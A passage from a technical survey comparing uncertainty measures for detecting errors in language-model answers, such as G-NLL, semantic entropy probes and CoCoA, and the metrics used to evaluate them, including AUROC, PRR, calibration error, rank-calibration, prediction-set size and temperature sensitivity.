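Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with 0.4, the best continuation of A has probability 0.5, and the best continuation of B has 0.9. The greedy answer starts with A and has probability 0.30, while the best answer starts with B and has 0.36. Aichberger and colleagues simulated 2,000 small distributions, with 20 possible tokens and four-token answers, for which they could compute the exact values. The greedy answer's probability was usually close to the true maximum, whereas entropy estimates still varied a lot even when based on several samples. On TriviaQA, the greedy answer's probability detected errors much better than the probability of a randomly sampled answer. Beam search, which tracks several candidate answers at once, improved detection only slightly further.

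G-NLL measures the probability of only one wording of an answer, a weakness that semantic entropy was meant to remove. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, G-NLL is 0.69, although the model gives the answer Paris a total probability of 0.9. Using the total probability of the largest cluster would fix this, but estimating it takes several samples. G-NLL also rises with the length of the answer, which can help or hurt depending on how a test marks answers.

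The experiments compared G-NLL with five entropy measures, each using ten samples. They covered Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each with and without instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP and NQ-Open. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models for G-NLL and its closest rival:

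| Answers and marking | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase, word overlap | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrase, LLM judge | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentence, LLM judge | 0.606 | 0.617 |

G-NLL scored highest in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer type and marking. The margins are small, but doing as well with one answer as other measures do with ten samples is a strong result. However, G-NLL lost all three comparisons on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, which matters because that model is the closest of the six to a commercial assistant. On that model's full-sentence answers, G-NLL scored 0.562, against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy.

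### Predicting semantic entropy from a hidden state

*Semantic Entropy Probes* moves the sampling to a training stage. For each training question, the program does the following:

1. It generates a greedy answer and stores the hidden state at one layer and one token position.
2. It samples ten answers at temperature 1 and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
3. It labels the entropy high or low. The cut-off is the value that minimises the squared distances of the entropies from the mean of their own group. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.6 and 2.0, the cut falls between 0.33 and 1.6.

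A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the hidden state h:

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training only has to find the weights w and the constant b, and it doesn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong. At run time the probe computes one weighted sum, which takes very little computation compared with generating a token. The probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly worse results. A system could use that version to decline a question without starting an answer.

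The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its mean semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no passages. Some of the high scores have a simpler explanation, because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

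The natural comparison for the entropy probe is a probe of the same design trained on correctness labels. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe. On datasets absent from the training, the entropy probe did better for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. One likely reason is that a correctness probe learns which topics the model gets wrong in one dataset, which doesn't transfer to others. Another is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to read from the hidden states than truth is. In these transfer tests, however, the entropy probes did worse than semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True), all of which used ten new samples.

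### The cost of scoring one question

The table counts what each measure needs beyond the answer shown to the user, assuming ten samples where a measure compares samples.

| Measure | Extra generations | Pairs of texts to compare | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL or perplexity | None | None | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| P(True) without samples | One short query | None | Probability of the token "True" |
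| Semantic entropy probe | None (ten per training question) | None (9 to 45 per training question) | Hidden states |
| Correctness probe | None | None | Hidden states, and labels for training |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 9 to 45 | Text |
| Average similarity, eigenvalue score or kernel entropy | 10 | 45 | Text |
| SPUQ with five paraphrases | 5, plus the paraphrases | 10 | Text |
| Inv-Entropy | 50, plus the paraphrases | 45 pairs of questions and up to 1,125 of answers | Text |

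Clustering ten answers takes between 18 and 90 runs of the entailment model, at two runs per pair. These runs need little compute if the entailment model is much smaller than the model under test. Generating the extra answers usually takes most of the added compute, and longer answers take more.

Single-answer scores can also assess each claim in a long text without generating new answers. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) score a claim by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that express it. The claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy needs at least 18 new answers per claim. Vashurin and colleagues, whose benchmark covers eleven tasks, also find that scores based on token probabilities, which take little compute, often perform about as well as scores that take more.

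### Comparisons on the same answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran sixteen detectors on the same stored answers from 17 datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the marker. Measures that needed samples got five per question, at temperature 1. The benchmark doesn't include G-NLL, but it does include perplexity, which ranks answers by their average log probability per token. The table gives the mean AUROC over the question-answering datasets:

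| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples support or contradict the main answer, and SAPLMA is a probe trained on correctness labels. Perplexity beat both sampling measures on all four models with far less computation. SAPLMA did better still, but it was trained on questions from the same dataset as the test, which is the most favorable setting for a probe. The entropy probe did much worse than SAPLMA on two of the models, and worse than in its original paper. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also scored 0.185 higher than semantic entropy, which it was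 trained to predict. Training can average out some of the noise in small samples, but a gap that large suggests the probe also picked up other features of the questions.

Sampling did better on harder reasoning. On TheoremQA, which asks for step-by-step answers to university-level science problems, length-normalised entropy over the five samples beat perplexity by 0.09 to 0.15 on every model. (Some of the benchmark's entries need checking, because these two measures have identical scores for Qwen3-8B in four of the eight types of task, which is almost impossible for different formulas.) On mathematics problems, semantic entropy scored only 0.51 to 0.62, but plain word overlap between the same samples scored 0.69 to 0.82. The samples clearly contained a usable signal, so the problem was probably the clustering, since two correct solutions rarely entail each other line by line.

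*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller benchmark, also favours the approach that needs less computation. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored 0.688, agreement among five samples scored 0.638, and semantic entropy ranked answers the wrong way round. This is weak evidence, since it comes from 600 answers by models with at most 3 billion parameters. The scores also pool subjects whose error rates differ by a factor of up to 37, so a measure could score higher just by distinguishing between subjects.

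Liang and colleagues measured how much a single pass through the network adds once the samples are available. They trained classifiers to predict correctness, first from features of the greedy answer and twenty samples, then with token probabilities added, then with hidden states as well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.894 and then 0.899. The largest gain, from 0.922 to 0.965, was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, which includes many questions on obscure subjects. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the gains were close to zero. The samples therefore contained most of the signal that these classifiers could use. The hidden states helped most on answers that the model was confident about, where samples tend to agree. Although the study dates from 2026, it tested models from 2024.

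### Long reasoning and a single path

The strongest evidence for sampling comes from tasks in which the model reasons at length. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models, the newest from August 2025.

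The share of ten samples that reached the same final answer was well calibrated across models and datasets. Three other methods failed:

- When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers, they mostly repeated a few high values.
- P(True) was close to 1 for many models, whether or not the answer was right.
- Claim-conditioned probability, which tries to count only the token choices that affect meaning, multiplies a confidence for every token. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give 0.00004, so long answers scored near zero regardless of quality.

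In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues asked models for a single answer letter and measured its probability. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, even on questions they got wrong, while the base models spread it more. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and likewise put nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their probabilities stayed informative. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause but couldn't test this.

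A score computed from one reasoning path can hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 1741 in 60% of runs and to 1747 in the other 40%, and that it then writes the year it has reached with probability 0.99. A score based on the final answer's probability would indicate near certainty in every run, but ten complete runs would show the split. Including the probability of the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because over thousands of tokens that probability mostly reflects length and wording.

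Single-answer scores may still be useful, because the study didn't test G-NLL or perplexity, and poorly calibrated scores can still rank answers well. If right answers get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.999, the scores are poorly calibrated but have an AUROC of 1. Counting agreement is also unusually easy when the final answer is a number or a verdict on a listed option. Sampling takes the most compute here, since reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so ten samples take about 42,000 tokens.

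### Combining probability with agreement

If the two signals miss different errors, a combination should catch more than either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) introduces CoCoA, which multiplies them:

CoCoA = u(y) × (1/N) Σ_i [1 − s(y, y_i)]

Here u(y) is the negative log probability of the main answer y, either in total or per token, and s is the similarity between y and each of N samples. If the main answer to the engraver question is 1741, with probability 0.6, u is 0.51. Six of the ten samples agree with it, so the average dissimilarity is 0.4 and the score is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.20. CoCoA needs ten samples and token probabilities, but only ten comparisons, because it compares each sample only with the main answer.

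Because the factors are multiplied, the token probabilities can't raise the score when every sample matches the main answer exactly, which makes the second factor zero. In practice, differently worded answers rarely have a similarity of exactly 1, so the token probabilities still have some effect. The original tests also used only base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B). Müller and colleagues would expect the token probabilities of these models to be more informative than those of most assistants.

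A test on newer models comes from researchers at the bank BNY. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared thirteen measures on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, using seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of five of them was:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
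| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Questions on long filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

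Von Neumann entropy, like kernel language entropy, uses graded similarities. Stacked is a classifier trained on labelled answers with both semantic and token features. TopK normally adds the average entropy over the most likely tokens to the variance of the model's confidence across the ten samples. GPT-5.4's interface returned only the chosen token's probability, so TopK used only the variance. It therefore also measured spread across samples, but in confidence rather than meaning.

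Semantic entropy did no better than chance on four of the seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 39% and 99% of the hallucinated questions had all their samples in one cluster, which makes the entropy zero. Some of these were presumably confident errors. In other cases, the clustering may have merged different answers, since Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings had a similarity above a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95. Hoche and colleagues found that contradictory answers can score that high. The results on financial summaries also suggest a problem with the clustering, since von Neumann entropy scored 0.750 using the same similarities without a threshold, while semantic entropy scored 0.492.

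Across the 26 usable pairs of model and dataset, the stacked classifiers led or tied in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five and the purely semantic measures in one. These rankings are uncertain, because on every dataset the top method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. Token evidence was also unreliable for some hallucinations. Among those whose samples formed a single cluster, 21% to 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer, depending on the dataset.

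None of the thirteen measures uses one answer alone, so the test doesn't show whether G-NLL would work well on GPT-5.4. The only probabilities G-NLL needs are those of the chosen tokens, which GPT-5.4 did provide. But G-NLL also requires greedy decoding, and many reasoning models no longer let users set the temperature. Their users would have to score a sampled answer, which worked clearly less well in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues.

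## Judging a measure by whether it predicts errors

Almost every comparison described so far treats an uncertainty measure as a tool for finding wrong answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) explicitly describes uncertainty scores as proxies for the correctness of a model's responses. The best argument for this view is based on how people use the scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses: a system can decline to answer, send the answer for further checking, or look up more information and try again. Each is worth doing only if the original answer was wrong.

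Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $10 and declining to answer costs $1. If q is the chance that the answer is wrong, answering costs $10q on average, so the company should answer whenever q is below 0.1. Nothing else about the model affects the decision, so on this view an uncertainty measure is useful only if it helps estimate q.

One objection is that a measure should describe the model's own state. If a model has settled on a false answer, low uncertainty is the correct reading and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues accept that such a measure could help researchers study models, but argue that it may be useless as a safeguard. They add that anyone who reports AUROC is already judging the measure by whether it predicts errors, because AUROC depends on correctness labels.

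Judging a measure only by whether it predicts errors gives credit to any signal that correlates with errors, even if it has little to do with uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures on four tasks with three older open models. In one task, the models wrote responses based on supplied documents, and human annotators marked the unsupported passages. For Llama 2 13B, counting the tokens in the response gave an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty measure reached 0.69. Longer responses have more room for mistakes, and the share of them containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length was barely better than chance at predicting hallucinations.

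A user with exactly this task can reasonably use answer length as a warning sign, but it wouldn't help where all answers are equally long. The uncertainty measures didn't transfer well either. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the dataset, the rankings of the measures had a correlation of only about 0.1 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones).

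### Rejection curves

A rejection curve, like the one Farquhar and colleagues used, shows how much accuracy a user gains by withholding the most uncertain answers, which AUROC doesn't show. It plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against coverage, the share of questions still answered.

Take the five answers used earlier to explain AUROC. From most to least certain, they were right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

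| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This ordering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Perfect ordering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Random ordering, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The mean in the last column is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, or AUARC. The most certain answers affect it most, because an error among them lowers the accuracy at nearly every level of coverage. Ordered from most to least certain, "wrong, right, right, right, wrong" and "right, wrong, right, wrong, right" both have an AUROC of 0.5, but their AUARCs are 0.50 and 0.65.

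The area also depends on the model's accuracy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that a very accurate model gets a high area with any measure. If 95% of the answers are right, a random ordering scores 0.95, and a perfect ordering scores less than 0.05 higher.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) removes most of this dependence by placing the area A on a scale from random to perfect:

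PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

For the five answers, PRR is 0.20 divided by 0.27, or about 0.75. A random ordering scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* uses PRR as its main score because it works well on datasets where right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse. PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) applies it to summaries and translations, for which AUROC would first need a cut-off between good and bad.

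### One name for several quantities

Papers calculate PRR over different parts of the rejection curve. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) uses only the first half, on the grounds that nobody wants a system that rejects more than half its outputs. *ReDAct* (2026) also stops at 50%, so that heavy rejection doesn't inflate the score. For the five answers, stopping at 50% leaves only the last three levels of coverage and lowers the PRR from 0.75 to 0.39. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% of the curve for one dataset and the first 30% for another, to match how common hallucinations are in each.

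*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes an older version of the curve in which random rejection gives a steadily falling line instead of a flat one. This happens if the curve shows the remaining errors as a share of all the original answers. The five answers then score 0.67. With right-or-wrong labels, the score from this version always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives no information beyond AUROC.

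The Inv-Entropy paper, by Song and colleagues, seems to use the name PRR for yet another quantity. It reports a PRR of 0.70 for kernel language entropy on TriviaQA, where the measure's AUROC was 0.33. A measure that ranks answers worse than chance can't close 70% of the gap between random and perfect ranking. Similarly, on the science questions of SciQ, P(True) had a PRR of 0.68 but an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than chance.

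Both numbers make sense if the reported PRR is the plain area A, without the normalisation. A random ordering's score would then equal the model's overall accuracy instead of zero. This would also explain why no measure scored above 0.52 on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 was prompted to return only the result and probably got most of the problems wrong.

The missing normalisation doesn't change which measure ranks first on a dataset, because normalising would rescale all of them in the same way. But a reader who compares these values with PRRs from other papers will think the measures are much better than they are. Some of the values also conflict. Semantic entropy on TriviaQA has a PRR of 0.517 in the main results and 0.787 in the appendix, with the same AUROC of 0.579.

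### Calibration and the Brier score

The company in the earlier example needs to know whether q is above or below 0.1, and a ranking can't provide that. It needs a calibrated score, meaning that of all the answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% are right. As a formula, the expected calibration error (ECE) used to test SPUQ is

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where bin m holds n_m of the n answers, grouped by confidence. A common variant, adaptive calibration error, puts the same number of answers in every bin, so that no bin depends on a handful of cases.

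The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The table shows three sets of confidence scores for the five answers. The calibration error uses one bin for the two most confident answers and one for the rest, or a single bin when all the scores are equal.

| Confidence in the five answers | AUROC | PRR | Brier score | ECE |
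|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| The square roots of these (0.95 to 0.71) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Taking square roots makes every score more confident but keeps the order. AUROC, AUARC and PRR depend only on the order, so they stay the same, while the Brier score and the calibration error both get worse. Calibration error doesn't measure how well a score ranks answers, as the constant score in the last row shows.

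The Brier score reflects both properties. It equals the calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, minus the resolution. Resolution is large when answers with different scores differ widely in how often they are right. The constant score has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Because p(1 − p) depends on the model and the questions, Brier scores from different models or datasets are not directly comparable.

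Both scores require probabilities, so a measure such as entropy, which can exceed 1, has to be converted first. Song and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never changes direction. This removes most of the miscalibration, so the Brier score then mainly reflects how well the measure separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Their Brier scores also support the suspicion that the reported PRR is the plain area, not the normalised one. If a measure ranks answers backwards, the fitted curve is nearly flat and the Brier score is close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. Kernel language entropy scored 0.188 on TriviaQA, which suggests an accuracy of about 75%. Its reported PRR of 0.70 is slightly below that accuracy, as the plain area should be when the ordering is worse than random. At that accuracy, the normalised PRR would be about −0.2 for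 kernel language entropy, and about 0.6 for Inv-Entropy instead of the reported 0.885.

### Tuning one temperature

Most tests of semantic measures report only how well the measures rank answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, also tested calibration. They sampled ten answers per question, clustered them by meaning, and computed a confidence score from the clusters in seven ways. The simplest score is the share of samples in the largest cluster, which also supplies the final answer.

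They compared a tuned temperature with those used by Kuhn and colleagues (0.5) and Farquhar and colleagues (1.0). For each model and dataset, they chose the single value that made the model's token probabilities best fit the reference answers to about 60,000 training questions. The table gives the adaptive calibration error of the simplest score on 2,000 test questions.

| Model and dataset | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Tuned |
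|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD with the passage | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

Tuning helped a lot when the models had to answer from memory. On Natural Questions, it also worked better for Llama than two more elaborate corrections. One of these learns a separate temperature for every token and had an error of 0.149. Lamb and colleagues suggest that it adapts too closely to words that carry no meaning.

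The error is smaller at a fixed temperature of 0.5 than at 1.0, which is odd. Qwen got only about a third of Natural Questions right, so an error of 0.487 must come largely from overconfidence, and a lower temperature should make that worse because the samples agree more. The two temperature labels may be swapped. That would not affect the comparison with the tuned temperature, which does better than both.

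The SQuAD row shows that a score can be well calibrated and still predict errors poorly. Given the passage, Qwen was right about 94% of the time and nearly always consistent, so its confidence matched its accuracy at every setting. But at temperature 1.0 the AUROC was only 0.534, so the score was almost useless for finding the remaining errors. The tuned temperature raised the AUROC to 0.726 but made calibration slightly worse.

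AUROC can change here because a new temperature produces new samples rather than rescaling existing scores. Tuning the temperature doesn't always improve AUROC. For Llama on Natural Questions, it raised a probability-weighted score's AUROC from 0.741 at temperature 0.5 to 0.810, but lowered another score's from 0.739 to 0.709. Tuning is also impossible on commercial models that ignore the temperature setting.

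### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues propose a test that sits between ranking and calibration. Their principle is that higher uncertainty should go with lower quality on average. Let reg(u) be the average quality of answers whose uncertainty is u. The rank-calibration error is

RCE = E | P(reg(U′) ≥ reg(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

where U and U′ are the uncertainties of two independently drawn answers and E is the average over U. If an answer is among the 10% least uncertain, the expected quality at its level of uncertainty should be among the top 10% too.

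The evaluator sorts the answers into equal-sized bins by uncertainty, then compares the bins' ranking by uncertainty with their ranking by average quality. Suppose the average quality in four bins, from least to most uncertain, is 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The middle two bins are in the wrong order, so each is one place off out of a possible three. The error is the average of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, or about 0.17.

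The test works on any scale, needs no cut-off between right and wrong, and gives the same result after any rescaling that preserves order. Huang and colleagues prove that, when answers are labelled right or wrong, a decreasing function can always turn a measure with zero rank-calibration error into calibrated probabilities. The company with the $10 errors could use these probabilities if it had labelled answers from which to estimate the function.

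But rank-calibration ignores how much the quality differs. Bins with average quality 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 have an error of zero, though the measure hardly separates good answers from bad. A low error therefore doesn't make a measure useful. A high one is a clear sign of trouble, and pure noise scores about a third when there are many bins. Llama 2 Chat scored as follows at temperature 1, with word overlap as the measure of quality:

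| Dataset | Negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy | Average dissimilarity | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.211 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| SQuAD | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.040 |

The negative log-likelihood of the answer was the best of the four on two datasets and by far the worst on the other. Labelled data can correct some of these faults. When Huang and colleagues replaced each score with the average answer quality in its bin, which can change the order of the bins, the error of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 on SQuAD fell from 0.100 to 0.037.

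### Strict users and rare alarms

All these metrics average over a whole test set, but a user acts on one answer at a time. Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages, so a measure can have an AUROC of 0.80 and still give high confidence to a dangerous error.

Chen and colleagues propose borrowing a test from research on privacy attacks that try to determine whether a model's training data included a particular record. An attack that identifies a few people's records with near certainty is a serious breach, even if it does no better than guessing on average. Researchers therefore measure how many records an attack correctly identifies when it almost never flags a record that wasn't in the training data. For uncertainty measures, Chen and colleagues would set the threshold so that fewer than 0.1% of right answers are flagged, and then report the share of wrong answers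 that are flagged.

Comparing measures by how many errors they detect at a low false-alarm rate can reverse a ranking based on AUROC. Suppose measure A scores half the wrong answers above every right answer and scatters the other half randomly among the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.75, and it detects at least half the errors with no false alarms. Measure B scores every wrong answer just above 80% of the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.80, but it detects no errors until it has flagged a fifth of the right answers.

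Different measures also flag different questions. Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy to the 10% rated most uncertain by P(True), using Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions. The two groups had a Jaccard similarity of 0.08, versus about 0.05 for two random groups of that size. A user who withheld the most uncertain 10% of answers would therefore have withheld largely different answers depending on the measure.

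The test is hard to run on existing data. The *Nature* experiments used 400 questions per dataset, so one false alarm would put the rate above 0.1%. With discrete semantic entropy, many questions also share the same score, because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes. If 1% of right answers come with ten samples that all differ in meaning, even the highest threshold that flags any answers gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

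Chen and colleagues worry about confident errors that the system lets through. These are missed alarms, so a low false-alarm rate also isn't quite what their argument calls for. A hospital that can't tolerate such errors should fix the share of missed errors at, say, 1%, and measure how many right answers it then has to withhold. Measure A does badly on this test because it scatters half of the errors at random, and catching nearly all of them would mean withholding almost every answer.

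### The size of prediction sets

Another proposal from Chen and colleagues is to judge measures by how well they work inside conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate answers instead of one. The set comes with a guarantee, for example that it contains a right answer for at least 90% of questions. A typical procedure is:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers and record how strongly the measure counts against the right answer to each, for instance as 1 minus its share of the samples.
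2. Sort these 99 numbers and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, keep every candidate whose number is at or below the threshold.

For the engraver's birth year, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the numbers are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.75 keeps 1741 and 1747, while 0.95 keeps all three years.

Since every measure has to reach the same coverage, the evaluator can compare the average size of the sets. A measure that often favours wrong answers gives the right ones high numbers, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. The evaluator can therefore see confident errors in the set size, even if the measure has a high AUROC. A user can also see whether a 90% guarantee means reading two candidate answers or twenty.

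Set size can only compare measures that score individual answers, such as semantic density or an answer's average similarity to the rest, so it can't be used to judge semantic entropy. The guarantee holds only on average, and only for new questions that resemble the labelled ones. A system could meet it with 100% coverage on easy questions and 50% on hard ones.

Confident errors can also make the coverage target impossible to reach. If the candidates come from ten samples and the right answer is among them for only 85% of questions, no threshold gives 90% coverage. In the extreme case Chen and colleagues describe, the set grows until it includes much of the vocabulary, but a set of sampled answers can't grow beyond the samples.

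## Judging a measure without correctness labels

AUROC, PRR, calibration error and the size of prediction sets all require correct answers, which many uses of language models lack. A short story can't be marked right or wrong, and a company testing a measure on last week's customer questions would first have to pay people to work out the answers. Song and colleagues therefore look for tests that need only the questions, so that anyone could run them on any dataset. Lamb and colleagues kept to short answers because calibration is hard to define for tasks such as summarisation, where outputs can be partly correct.

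Chen and colleagues add that nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be about a question, so correctness is only a stand-in, but they prefer it to having no outside standard. They point out that a lawyer can present an argument in many ways, but each case the argument cites either exists or doesn't. They recommend splitting long texts into claims and checking each one against outside sources. They would also test every measure first on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Checking claims works for factual writing, but it requires collecting evidence for every claim and doesn't help with a story or a business plan.

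### A right answer can be lucky

Even a perfectly accurate correctness label is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. A model that picks at random between two dates, one of them correct, will be right about half the time, and those correct answers get the same label as correct answers it gives with high confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 60% chance on the other half. On average, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong in the first group, and 30 right and 20 wrong in the second. Now take an uncertainty score that equals the true chance of error, 0.1 or 0.4. The 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones form 1,875 pairs:

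- In 900 pairs, the wrong answer comes from the second group and the right one from the first, so the order is correct.
- In 825 pairs, both answers come from the same group and tie.
- In 150 pairs, the order is wrong.

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 1,312.5 divided by 1,875, or 0.70. No score that depends only on the question can be expected to do better. On real data nobody knows this limit, so an AUROC of 0.70 could come from a mediocre measure or a perfect one.

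The ceiling doesn't apply to scores for individual answers, such as semantic density, because they can separate right and wrong answers to the same question. It also changes if the test grades the greedy answer, which isn't sampled at random. The greedy answer is usually right when 60% of the samples are, so most questions in both groups would count as right. Telling the groups apart would then improve a measure's score very little, even though a user who draws one sample is four times as likely to get a wrong answer in the second group as in the first.

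*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reduces the noise by drawing 15 answers to each question and using the share that are correct. If the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, that share typically differs from the true chance by about 0.13. But this method needs 15 labels per question instead of one, which worsens the shortage of labels.

### Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty

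Song and colleagues replace the labels with an assumption about temperature. Raising the temperature makes the model's choices more random, so they expect a good measure to rise too. Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty (TSU) is the share of questions on which it does. For a set D of questions and temperatures T₁ < T₂ < … < Tₙ,

TSU = (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} 1[U(x, T₁) < U(x, T₂) < … < U(x, Tₙ)]

where U(x, T) is the measure's value for question x at temperature T, and 1[…] is 1 if every inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A question with scores of 0.33, 0.80 and 1.10 at three temperatures counts as a success. One with 0.33, 0.33 and 1.10 does not.

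If the scores at n temperatures came in random order without ties, each of the n! orders would be equally likely, and only one rises at every step. The chance level is therefore 1/n!, or 50% for two temperatures, 17% for three and 4% for four.

Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. On TriviaQA, the TSU of four measures was as follows, in per cent:

| Temperatures compared | Chance | Semantic entropy | Average dissimilarity | LUQ | Inv-Entropy |
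|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 50 | 12 | 25 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.7 and 1.0 | 50 | 14 | 33 | 31 | 66 |
| 1.0 and 1.4 | 50 | 17 | 45 | 48 | 78 |
| 0.3 and 1.4 | 50 | 26 | 49 | 52 | 93 |
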